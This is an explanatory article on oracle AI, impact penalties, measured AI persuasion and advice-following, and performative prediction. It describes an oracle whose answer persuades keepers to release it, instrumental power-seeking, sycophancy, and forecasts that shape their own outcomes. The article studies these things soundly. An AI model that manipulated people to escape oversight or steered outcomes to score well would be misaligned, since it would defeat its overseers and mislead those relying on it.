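# Impact exerted through human responses to an AI system's outputs

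## Answer-giving systems and the idea of low impact

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. It does not send emails, place orders or move machinery, so it changes anything that matters only when a person reads an answer, comes to believe something and then acts differently. Such a change is a *human-mediated effect*, meaning one that an output produces only through what people believe or do because of it.

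Researchers have hoped for years that restricting a very capable AI system to answering questions would make it safer. Researchers have also tried to define mathematically an AI system that does its job while leaving the rest of the world mostly unchanged. These ideas are hard to combine because an answer is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting on it changes the world, perhaps by a lot.

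### Oracles and advisers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle as one way to handle a superintelligent system whose goals might be flawed. A system with flawed goals and access to networks, money and factories can pursue those goals directly. Leave it only a text channel, and every bad plan has to go through a reader, who can doubt the answer, check it or ignore it. Armstrong made the comparison bluntly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*: oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs", and their keepers can add further precautions on top. He also named what remains, which is traps, social engineering and people simply coming to depend on the oracle. (Dependence needs no ill will on anyone's part.)

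Matching a powerful agent's goals to human values is an unsolved problem. A second motive for building an oracle, which Sarma and Hay (2017) describe in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, was the hope that it would let researchers put this problem off and then help them solve it. Sarma and Hay also use "oracle" in a weaker sense, for a component that answers queries in one domain. Their example is a computer algebra system, which does integrals and solves equations. Such a component is fairly harmless within its domain, though they warn that a larger system could exploit the component's flaws to give a user answers that are hard to verify.

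The current version of the proposal rests on a different argument, which traces the danger to agency, meaning the pursuit of goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that staying in operation and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a capable agent is likely to adopt them as subgoals whatever its designers asked for. The paper's alternative, "Scientist AI", is a system that explains data and assigns probabilities to statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with earlier oracle designs, which were meant to contain a finished superintelligence. The new aim is to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all, which would make safety depend much less on containment if it works.

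Most systems that people consult today are not oracles in the strict sense, because the same model that answers a question may also run code or book a flight. They belong to the broader category of *advisers*, which are systems whose answers inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. Google Maps is an example that predates chatbots. It works out a route and shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, attributes the example to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

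A system is an adviser when a person decides whether to act on its output, though the output may look the same when no person is involved. Suppose a system at a dam outputs "open gate 4". If an operator reads this and decides to pull the lever, the effects downstream are human-mediated. If the output goes straight to a motor, the effects are direct, and the system is a question-answerer only in a technical sense.

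### What a perfect box leaves open

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even if engineers confine an oracle perfectly, "there remains a problem: the AI can affect the world through its answers."

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a very simple model of the problem. The oracle starts in one state, just after someone has asked it a question, and picks one output from a list. Nearly every output ends the episode in the ordinary way. At least one output, labelled *e*, eventually leads people to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward picks *e*. This result follows from two assumptions: that a message like *e* exists, and that escape brings the most reward. They assume this worst case deliberately, because nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, and a design that withstands the worst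 case should withstand milder ones. Their only evidence that such messages exist comes from informal role-playing games, in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the person playing the supervisor surprisingly often.

Ordinarily, an answer-giving system affects the world when a reader acts sensibly on an honest answer, rather than by escaping. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, notes that people consult an oracle because they want the answer to move them, so influence on the world is "the point rather than a bug". Heitzig's concern is limited to cases where several different answers would each come true once announced. A system that picks one of them is making a choice about the world that the person asking did not delegate to it.

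Designers of predict-only systems now accept that answering is a way of acting. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues concede that a forecast about an election could change the result, and they suggest withholding an output when its influence would breach ethical guidelines. The 2026 design implements this with a guardrail that estimates the probability of specified harms both if the system releases its answer and if it abstains. When releasing the answer adds too much risk, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol instead.

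### The low-impact agent

A *low-impact agent* is built to do its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The enchanted broom in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice is a counterexample, since it fills the cauldron as ordered and then floods the house.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with tasks that sound just as harmless. Shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam. Killing a patient and destroying every cell in her body does get rid of her cancer. A designer can tack on prohibitions ("and don't kill anyone"), but the list has to grow with the system's power, and somebody has to think of every item. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to penalise change in general, which gives the agent an objective of the form

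U = u − μR

The agent maximises U. The function u measures how well it does its task, such as filtering spam. R measures how much the agent changes the world, and the scaling factor μ sets how much that change counts against task success. The subtracted term, μR, is the *impact penalty*.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound. If u ranges from 0 to 1 and doing nothing gives R = 0, then doing nothing is worth at least 0. Any plan with μR above 1 is worth less than 0 however well it performs the task, so the agent rejects it. Without the bound, enough paperclips could outweigh any amount of disruption.

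Choosing μ is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the obvious procedure is safe, which is to start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing and then lower it until the agent does something useful. The agent might stay idle through a million small reductions and then become dangerous on the next one, without first being useful.

R also needs a *baseline* to measure change against, and they use a world in which the AI never starts. To make that world possible, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The agent has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X. The two worlds will always differ at the level of atoms, so the formulas they try for R are all meant to ignore these differences but still register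 a takeover of the planet.

For a system that gives answers, silence is another natural baseline. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer among the oracle's options, and the 2026 guardrail compares releasing an answer with abstaining. But a system's silence can have different effects from its absence. An official who gets no answer may read something into the silence, or may just have lost an hour, whereas an official whose city never bought the system might already be talking to a hydrologist.

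A *side effect* is a change that the agent causes and that is not part of its task. For a robot that paints a car pink, the pink car is the task and a wrecked garage is a side effect. Applying this distinction to an oracle gives odd results. If the task is to give an accurate answer, it ends once the text appears on the screen, and everything the reader does afterwards is a side effect, including what she wanted the answer for. If the task is instead to bring about a good decision, the system again has a goal in the outside world, which its designers were trying to avoid.

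People's reactions make low impact hard to achieve even when the agent's task doesn't involve giving advice. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that the mere fact that an AI did something might make the news and go on to affect economic policy or the future of AI development. The agent can foresee this. There may then be no safe setting of μ, because every visible action has a large impact, leaving idleness as the only low-impact option. They therefore recommend putting the agent in a box, with the unusual purpose of keeping people from noticing that the AI is running.

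### A flood, with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, a river is rising and a city official has to decide tonight whether to evacuate. The expected number of deaths is 20 if she evacuates and 500 if she does not. She asks an adviser what to do, and the chance that she orders the evacuation depends on the answer.

| What the system returns | Probability that she evacuates | Expected deaths |
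|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.2 | 404 |
| A hedged answer | 0.3 | 356 |
| A plain "evacuate" | 0.9 | 68 |

If p is the probability that she evacuates, expected deaths are 20p + 500(1 − p), or 500 − 480p. Raising p by 0.1 therefore reduces expected deaths by 48.

The route runs from output to belief to decision to outcome. The output is a word on a screen. It may lead her to believe that the flood is now likely, or that she will lose her job if she ignores the computer and people drown. Either belief leads to the same decision, which is to give the order. The outcome then depends on the river, the buses and the residents. The answer affects none of those directly and, in this example, only raises p.

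Any link can fail. She may not believe the answer, or she may believe it but lack the authority to act. A real evacuation would also depend on thousands of further decisions by residents, some of whom would refuse to leave. The figure of 20 deaths implicitly includes the effects of all of this.

### Difference, responsibility and penalty

People often conflate three questions about an effect like this one: whether the answer made a difference, whether the system is responsible for what followed, and whether an impact penalty should count the effect.

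How much difference the answer makes depends on what it is compared with. "Evacuate" saves 336 lives in expectation compared with silence, and 288 compared with the hedged answer. These figures are averages over what she might do, so they do not show whether the answer changed her decision on a particular night. If the system returned "evacuate" and she gave the order, she might have given it anyway. Suppose the answer never talks her out of an evacuation she would otherwise have ordered. Then the 0.9 probability that she orders an evacuation after the answer includes a 0.2 probability that she would have ordered one without it. Given that she gave the order, the chance that the answer changed her decision is therefore 0.7/0.9, or about 78%.

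Making a difference to an outcome is not enough to be responsible for it, since the rain upstream made a difference too. The official had the authority to decide and was free to disregard the advice. Whether her free choice relieves the system, or the company that built it, of responsibility for the effect is a moral and legal question that probabilities cannot settle. There can also be blame when the advice made no difference. Suppose the adviser returns "stay put" without having any river data, and the official ignores it and evacuates, just as she would have done with no answer. Whoever gave her that system still bears some blame.

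Whether a penalty should count the effect is a design question about how the system will behave if its objective includes that penalty. The answer can differ from whether the system caused the effect or is to blame for it. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots and not biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast changed the result through a person's decision. They argue that it still should not count as high impact, because many other trifles could have swung such a close election. They want the penalty R to respond to changes that are predictable in advance.

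The flood is a difficult case for an impact penalty because it is predictable in advance. R measures distance from the baseline, regardless of whether the change is for the better. A plain "evacuate" moves the city further from where silence would have left it than a hedged answer does. Other things equal, a penalty that counts what the official does will therefore push the system towards hedging, which would mean 288 more expected deaths. Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to exempt the content of the message from the penalty. The system can then return either "evacuate" or a disastrous message without penalty, and they warn that the exempted message can still be very dangerous.

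The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe would treat the flood differently because it tests for added harm rather than the size of the change. If the specified harm is mass drowning, answering "evacuate" lowers the risk relative to abstaining, so the guardrail would allow the answer. But someone has to specify the harms first, and low impact was attractive mainly because it would spare designers that job.

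## How far people's beliefs and decisions follow an AI system's answers

The evacuation example used made-up probabilities, with a plain "evacuate" raising the chance of the order from 0.2 to 0.9. Researchers have measured this kind of effect in voters, charity donors, people with health or relationship problems, and novices in a laboratory. Some of the effects are large, but most studies cover only part of the path from output to outcome, and their results are harder to combine than they seem.

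### Multiplying the links

Consider everyone who might read a given answer. Let *e* be the share of them who see it, *b* the share of those whose belief it changes, *d* the share of those who decide differently as a result, and *o* the average change in the outcome for each changed decision. The average effect per person is then

effect = e × b × d × o

If one factor is small, the whole effect is small. Suppose a town of 100,000 voters holds a referendum on a bridge, and a chatbot can convert one in ten of the opponents it talks to, which would be a very high rate by the standards of political campaigning. If only 2,000 opponents talk to it, it converts 200 people, and if half of them vote, it changes 100 votes. That wouldn't change the result unless the vote was already very close.

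A small change in belief can also change a decision. Suppose the flood official orders an evacuation only if she puts the chance of a serious flood at 50% or more, and she currently puts it at 49%. An answer that moves her to 51% changes her order, and this changes the expected number of deaths by 480, even though the shift in her belief would be hard to detect in a survey.

The formula is valid only if each factor describes the people for whom the previous link held, so *d* must come from people whose beliefs the answer changed, not from the public at large. But researchers usually measure *b* in one group and *d* in another. The formula also assumes that the answer has its effect only by changing the belief that *b* measures, which is doubtful.

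### How far a conversation moves belief

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

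The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points on this scale, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. These averages do not show what share of people changed their minds. A 10-point average could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, and the consequences would be very different if people act only once their support passes some threshold.

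A back-and-forth conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. An oracle that returns a single block of text is more like the message than the conversation, but those percentages imply that the message alone still moved opinion by about 7 points. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

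The same instruction made the models less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims as accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. The models probably made more errors because they produced so many claims, and those errors probably weren't why the arguments persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive.

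Opinions about election candidates seem harder to move, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one candidate to more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from traditional campaign advertising. The effects were larger among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles tested before their own countries' 2025 elections. Scientific American also reported that many participants still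 felt persuaded a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings, because participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments in which AI and a range of human persuaders competed to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The elite debaters among the persuaders, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of these debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

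| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

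The case for oracles relies partly on readers being able to doubt or check an answer. Doubt is only a safeguard if it tracks errors, and in these experiments it didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The comparison with an oracle isn't entirely fair, because participants were chatting about policy for a quarter of an hour with very little at stake, and an engineer who receives a reactor design from an oracle would presumably spend longer on it.

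Changes in belief also fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The right value of *b* therefore depends on when the person decides. The flood official acts the same night, but someone who votes ten months after a conversation retains only a small part of the original shift.

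These experiments provide the least evidence about exposure, because the researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues name voluntary engagement as perhaps the most important limit on political persuasion by AI, since few people will choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. People who want advice about a rash or a failing marriage, however, start the conversation themselves and want the answer to influence them, so exposure is close to automatic.

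Another reason not to apply the persuasion figures directly to advisers is that the models were instructed to persuade, while most systems that answer questions are not (though training that rewards influence could produce similar behaviour without the instruction). The figures measure how far current models can shift opinions in a short text conversation when asked to, so they don't show how far an ordinary answer moves the person who asked for it.

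### From opinions to petitions and donations

Most researchers measure opinions, because that is easy, and hope that behaviour follows. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether it does with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted participants as signing only if, after talking to an AI system, they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the campaign.

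Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are comparable to or larger than those of many face-to-face canvassing campaigns. How much a conversation increased support for the petition was only weakly related to how much it increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

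A correlation of 0.05 across only 15 conditions is weak evidence on its own, because by the standard approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. The direct comparison of prompts is more convincing. In the first experiment, prompting the models to give information about the issue nearly tripled the effect on support, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but did not increase the effect on signing, which was 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures.

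The explanation may be that opinions and signing changed mostly in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinion change was concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Suppose an audience is half opponents and half supporters. A conversation changes the minds of 20% of the opponents, but none of them sign. It changes no supporter's mind, but 30% of the supporters sign who otherwise wouldn't have. Belief has changed in 10% of the audience, and the share who sign has risen by 15 percentage points. Because nobody whose belief changed went on to sign, *d* is zero, and the formula, which is a product of links, predicts no effect.

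The supporters may still have acted on a new belief. The survey asked whether people supported the petition and the organisation behind it. A supporter who signs after the conversation may have learnt that signing takes two minutes, or come to think that signatures accomplish something, and the survey did not measure those beliefs. This makes an adviser's effect harder to estimate, because an answer can be the reason a person acts without changing her stated opinion.

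The results were similar for donations. In the fourth experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. Much of the difference came from the size of the donations, since the share of people who donated was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the earlier conversations with the AI nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants gave.

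Signing a petition and giving away part of a small windfall are real acts, but they are easy, and a person can do both before the effect of the conversation wears off. Neither experiment shows how many people would change their vote, refuse a vaccine or move house.

### Weight of advice

When an adviser's answer is a number, there is a standard way of measuring how much of it a person takes. She gives an initial estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is

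weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If an official expects a river to peak at 4 metres, the adviser forecasts 6 metres, and the official settles on 5.5, the weight of advice is (5.5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or 0.75.

If the flood wall is 5.6 metres high and the official evacuates only when she expects the river to overtop it, a weight of 0.75 on the advice leads her to expect 5.5 metres and do nothing. With a weight of 0.85, she would have expected 5.7 metres and ordered the evacuation. An average weight doesn't show how many people change their decisions. If 100 officials in her position each give the forecast a weight of 0.5, they all expect 5 metres and nobody evacuates. If 50 of them adopt the forecast and 50 ignore it, the average weight is still 0.5, but 50 cities evacuate.

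The measure also fails when the advice matches the person's own estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Such advice can still have a large effect on decisions. An official who already expects 6 metres but doesn't trust her own judgement may act only once the adviser's forecast agrees with hers.

Nor does a high weight show that someone is relying on the system too much, since she should adopt a correct forecast fully. *Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong, or following it more closely than its quality warrants, so an experimenter who wants to detect it needs to know how good the advice is and should preferably vary its quality. Landes and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with moral advice by varying how well the AI justified its recommendations. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, people seldom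 adopted the advice when its justification was bad. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that readers respond to the quality of an argument. But a fluent system can write a good argument for a bad recommendation, and the persuasion experiments suggest that readers may not notice false claims in it.

Much personal advice, such as "Tell your sister what you told me", isn't numerical, so researchers can't measure how far it shifts a person's estimate. Instead, they generally ask people whether they followed it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, a randomised trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while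 a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. The rate was still above 60% for advice that the researchers' software classed as high-stakes, and it was 62% among people who rated their own problem as very severe.

People in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, also received some advice, and 59.5% of them reported following it. The 16-point gap between the groups is hard to interpret because the advice was about different things, such as a marriage in one group and watercolours in the other. The trial also had no group with the same problems and no advice, so it can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. For example, if GPT-4o advised a woman to see her doctor about knee pain and she went, she counts as having followed the advice even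 if she had booked the appointment the week before.

In the trial, giving the model access to participants' personal details raised the rate at which they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Unlike some of the trial's other results, this effect can be read as causal, because the researchers varied access at random among people with comparable problems. The effect is modest, at about 4 percentage points, and personalisation also did very little for political persuasion in the 2025 experiments.

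A high rate of following may also mean that the advice required little change. *Tailored to you* cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found AI systems more sycophantic than crowds of people when giving advice, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. If someone wants to quit her job and the system encourages her, she will probably report that she followed its advice, whether or not it affected her decision.

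### Outcomes and randomised trials

Participants in the UK trial followed the personal advice they received, but Luettgau and colleagues found no gain in their measured well-being. Compared with the control group's, it was slightly lower straight after the conversation and no different two to three weeks later. If impact is treated as a product of links, the decision factor looks high and the outcome factor looks close to zero.

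However, general well-being is a crude measure for this purpose. One person might have repaired a friendship and another might have had a suspicious mole removed, and neither event would necessarily show up in an average mood score two weeks later. The trial also couldn't detect much damage from bad advice, because the researchers had added a filter that caught harmful replies and generated new ones. The filter was rarely needed, since a review found only 0.09% of the model's messages to be potentially harmful.

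A trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) is a more direct example of answers failing to change an outcome. Novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some without. On the primary measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even when a model answers a question about laboratory work correctly and a novice believes the answer and tries to act on it, the attempt can fail because the novice lacks practice, patience or steady hands.

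This kind of experiment, called a *human uplift study*, measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. The experimenter decides at random who gets access, so the two groups are similar, on average, in talent, motivation and everything else. A difference in results that is too big to be luck can therefore be attributed to the access, without relying on participants' own accounts of whether the system helped them.

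The result, though, is an average effect of access. It doesn't show whose outcomes the answers changed, just as the flood figures could not show whether the answer changed the official's mind on a particular night. A null result also doesn't show which step failed. Participants may have asked the wrong questions, disbelieved good answers or followed them clumsily, and distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring each step.

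For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies and collected the problems they had met. Control groups are hard to keep away from AI when it is built into everyday software, and if they use it, the measured effect will be too small. A company may update the model partway through the study. Participants get better at using such systems from one year to the next, so a result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Volunteers recruited through social media may also be quite unlike the people a government is worried about.

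The studies that the experts discussed were also often small, with a median of 110 participants and a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Suppose 6% of people succeed at a task without help. In a trial of 110 people split evenly, about three of the 55 people in the control group would succeed, and chance alone could easily double or halve that number. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate to 12%. When success is rare, a small trial that finds no significant difference therefore cannot rule out a substantial relative effect. The 5.2% and 6.6% likewise do not prove that the models were useless, and they describe mid-2025 models, so later ones may differ.

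A trial with individual participants can't easily measure effects that appear only when nearly everybody uses a system. If researchers give a navigation app to 100 drivers, they can find out whether those drivers arrive sooner, but they won't see how the app's forecast changes the traffic when 100,000 drivers receive the same shortcut and cause a jam.

### Reliance in everyday use

Trials measure what happens to people who agreed to take part. Researchers study records of real conversations to learn what people do with AI systems in ordinary life, but these records have no control group.

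*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) reports safety scores for real health conversations between ChatGPT and users in four Global South countries, on a scale from 1 (least safe) to 7. Depending on the country, between 20.6% and 26.3% of the conversations scored 3 or below, the high-risk band. Most of these scored 2.

The study assessed each reply twice, once from the text alone and once with the user's profile. Whether advice posed a risk to a user depended on their profile, but the text alone was enough to judge how serious the harm would be if it occurred. An adviser that knows nothing about the user can therefore give advice that seems safe but is unsafe for that person. Ibuprofen, for example, is fine for most adults but dangerous for some people with kidney disease.

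These rates and the much lower 0.09% of harmful messages in the UK trial measure different things. The UK figure counts individual messages, while *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* scores each conversation by its least safe message. One bad reply therefore puts a whole conversation in the high-risk band, and long conversations have more chances to contain one. The two studies also use different standards of safety.

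More importantly, the scores measure the advice, not whether the user believed it, acted on it or came to harm. Sharma and colleagues (January 2026) face the same limitation. They looked in real conversations for patterns of disempowerment, roughly meaning signs that people were handing over their own judgement to the system. If a woman asks the system what to think about her husband and thanks it for the answer, the transcript doesn't show what she would have thought otherwise.

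A user's follow-up message confirming that she acted doesn't show that the system's answer caused her to act. In the flood example, 22% of the evacuation orders that follow an "evacuate" answer would have come without it. A woman who leaves her husband after a long conversation with a chatbot may have decided months earlier and wanted someone to tell. Without the chatbot, she might have heard the same thing from a friend or an internet forum. People in distress may also consult a chatbot more because things are already going badly, in which case heavy reliance and bad outcomes will appear together even if the answers do no harm. These factors can hide real effects as well as create apparent ones, since a chatbot that helps people in serious trouble will still have many unhappy users.

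For *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lai, Nimmo and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm that generative AI might do to the information people receive. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine relied on one-off surveys or experiments with limited topics. Lai and colleagues argue that to show AI caused a change in the world, researchers have to be able to tell where people used it, know what things were like beforehand and account for other changes at the time.

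A hospital whose doctors use an AI system for diagnosis can sometimes meet these requirements by logging each answer, recording whether the doctor followed it, and comparing what happened to the patients. No such record exists when a patient consults a chatbot at home. She may never mention it to her doctor, and she may not be able to separate its influence from that of everything else she read. The AI company and the health service would have to combine their records to connect her conversation with her health, and Lai and colleagues warn that this raises serious privacy and ethical problems.

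## Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasts are easier to check than most answers because the predicted event, such as a flood, either happens or doesn't. This suggests keeping an oracle honest by rewarding it only for accuracy, which gives it no reason to influence people provided that its forecasts don't affect the outcomes. If people act on a forecast in ways that change the outcome, announcing the forecast can make it accurate, and the system can raise its score by influencing what happens.

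### Public forecasts that still come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce reliable economic forecasts. He thought firms and investors would react to any authoritative forecast in ways that necessarily made it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, traces the first formal reply to 1954. That year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about price forecasts, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. All three argued that a public forecast can still come true if people's reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

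Let x be the forecast of a candidate's vote share, from 0 to 1, and let R(x) be the share she gets after the forecaster announces x. A *fixed point* is a forecast that comes true once announced, so that R(x) = x. The gap R(x) − x can't be negative when the forecast is 0, because a vote share can't be below 0, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 1, because a vote share can't be above 1. If R is continuous, the gap has no jumps, so it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is a fixed point.

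Suppose voters favour the underdog, so that a candidate forecast to get a share x of the vote actually gets R(x) = 0.7 − 0.5x. If the forecaster announces 60%, she gets 40%, and if he announces 40%, she gets 50%. If he announces 46.7%, she gets 46.7%. The forecast still affects the election, but the forecaster has allowed for its effect.

The argument fails when the reaction does jump. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large wave of infections is above one half, and otherwise does nothing. Distancing always prevents the wave, and doing nothing always allows it. No forecast probability can then be correct, because the wave never comes after a forecast above one half and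 always comes after a forecast of one half or less.

Sharp thresholds like this are more likely when one official decides than when a million people do. If each person has a slightly different threshold, a small change in the forecast changes the decisions of only a few of them, so the total reaction is close to continuous.

### An accurate forecast with a large effect

A fixed point can be a long way from what would have happened without a forecast. For an experiment on training an oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke invented a set of companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts, because investors and consumers react to it. Their rule is

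profit = 0.7b + 0.6o

where b is the profit the company would have made with no forecast and o is the forecast. For a company with b = 6, the rule gives these results:

| Forecast | Profit that follows | Error in the forecast | Change from no forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 | +2.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | +4.5 |

The company's profit would be 6 if nobody heard a forecast, but announcing a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, the solution of o = 4.2 + 0.6o. Announcing it raises profit from 6 by 4.5, or 75%, yet an auditor who compared the forecast with the accounts would find no error.

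Only a forecast of 3 leaves profit the same as it would have been with no forecast, and 3 is half the true figure. In this table, more accurate forecasts have a larger effect on the company. A designer can't make an oracle both accurate and low-impact here, at least if impact means distance from what would have happened with no forecast.

The rule has a fixed point because each extra unit of forecast adds only 0.6 units of profit. If it added one unit or more, profit would exceed every forecast. Simon avoids this by assuming an upper limit on the outcome, as there is for a vote share.

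### Performative stability and optimality

Machine-learning researchers came to this problem much later. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded this area of research, calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges her a high interest rate, and the higher payments make her more likely to default.

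Their framework describes a model by its parameters, θ, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when an institution puts model θ to use. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average error of model θ on the data that results from using some model φ, which may or may not be the same one. A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if

θₛ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

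and a model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if

θₒ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here "arg min" means the choice of θ that makes the risk smallest. A stable model is the best one for the world its own use has produced, so retraining it on fresh data doesn't change it. An optimal model has the smallest error when each candidate is tested in the world it would produce. The institution can check that a model is stable using data it already has, but to check that it is optimal, it has to know what would have happened if it had used every other model.

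In the company example, 10.5 is both stable and optimal, because its error is zero. Stable and optimal predictions can differ when outcomes involve chance. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With the example's two parameters set to 0.1 and 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 62.5% for one type of coin, which is how often heads then comes up. The optimal model predicts 66.7% for the same type, and heads comes up 63.3% of the time. This prediction is slightly off, but the optimal model's average squared error is lower because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

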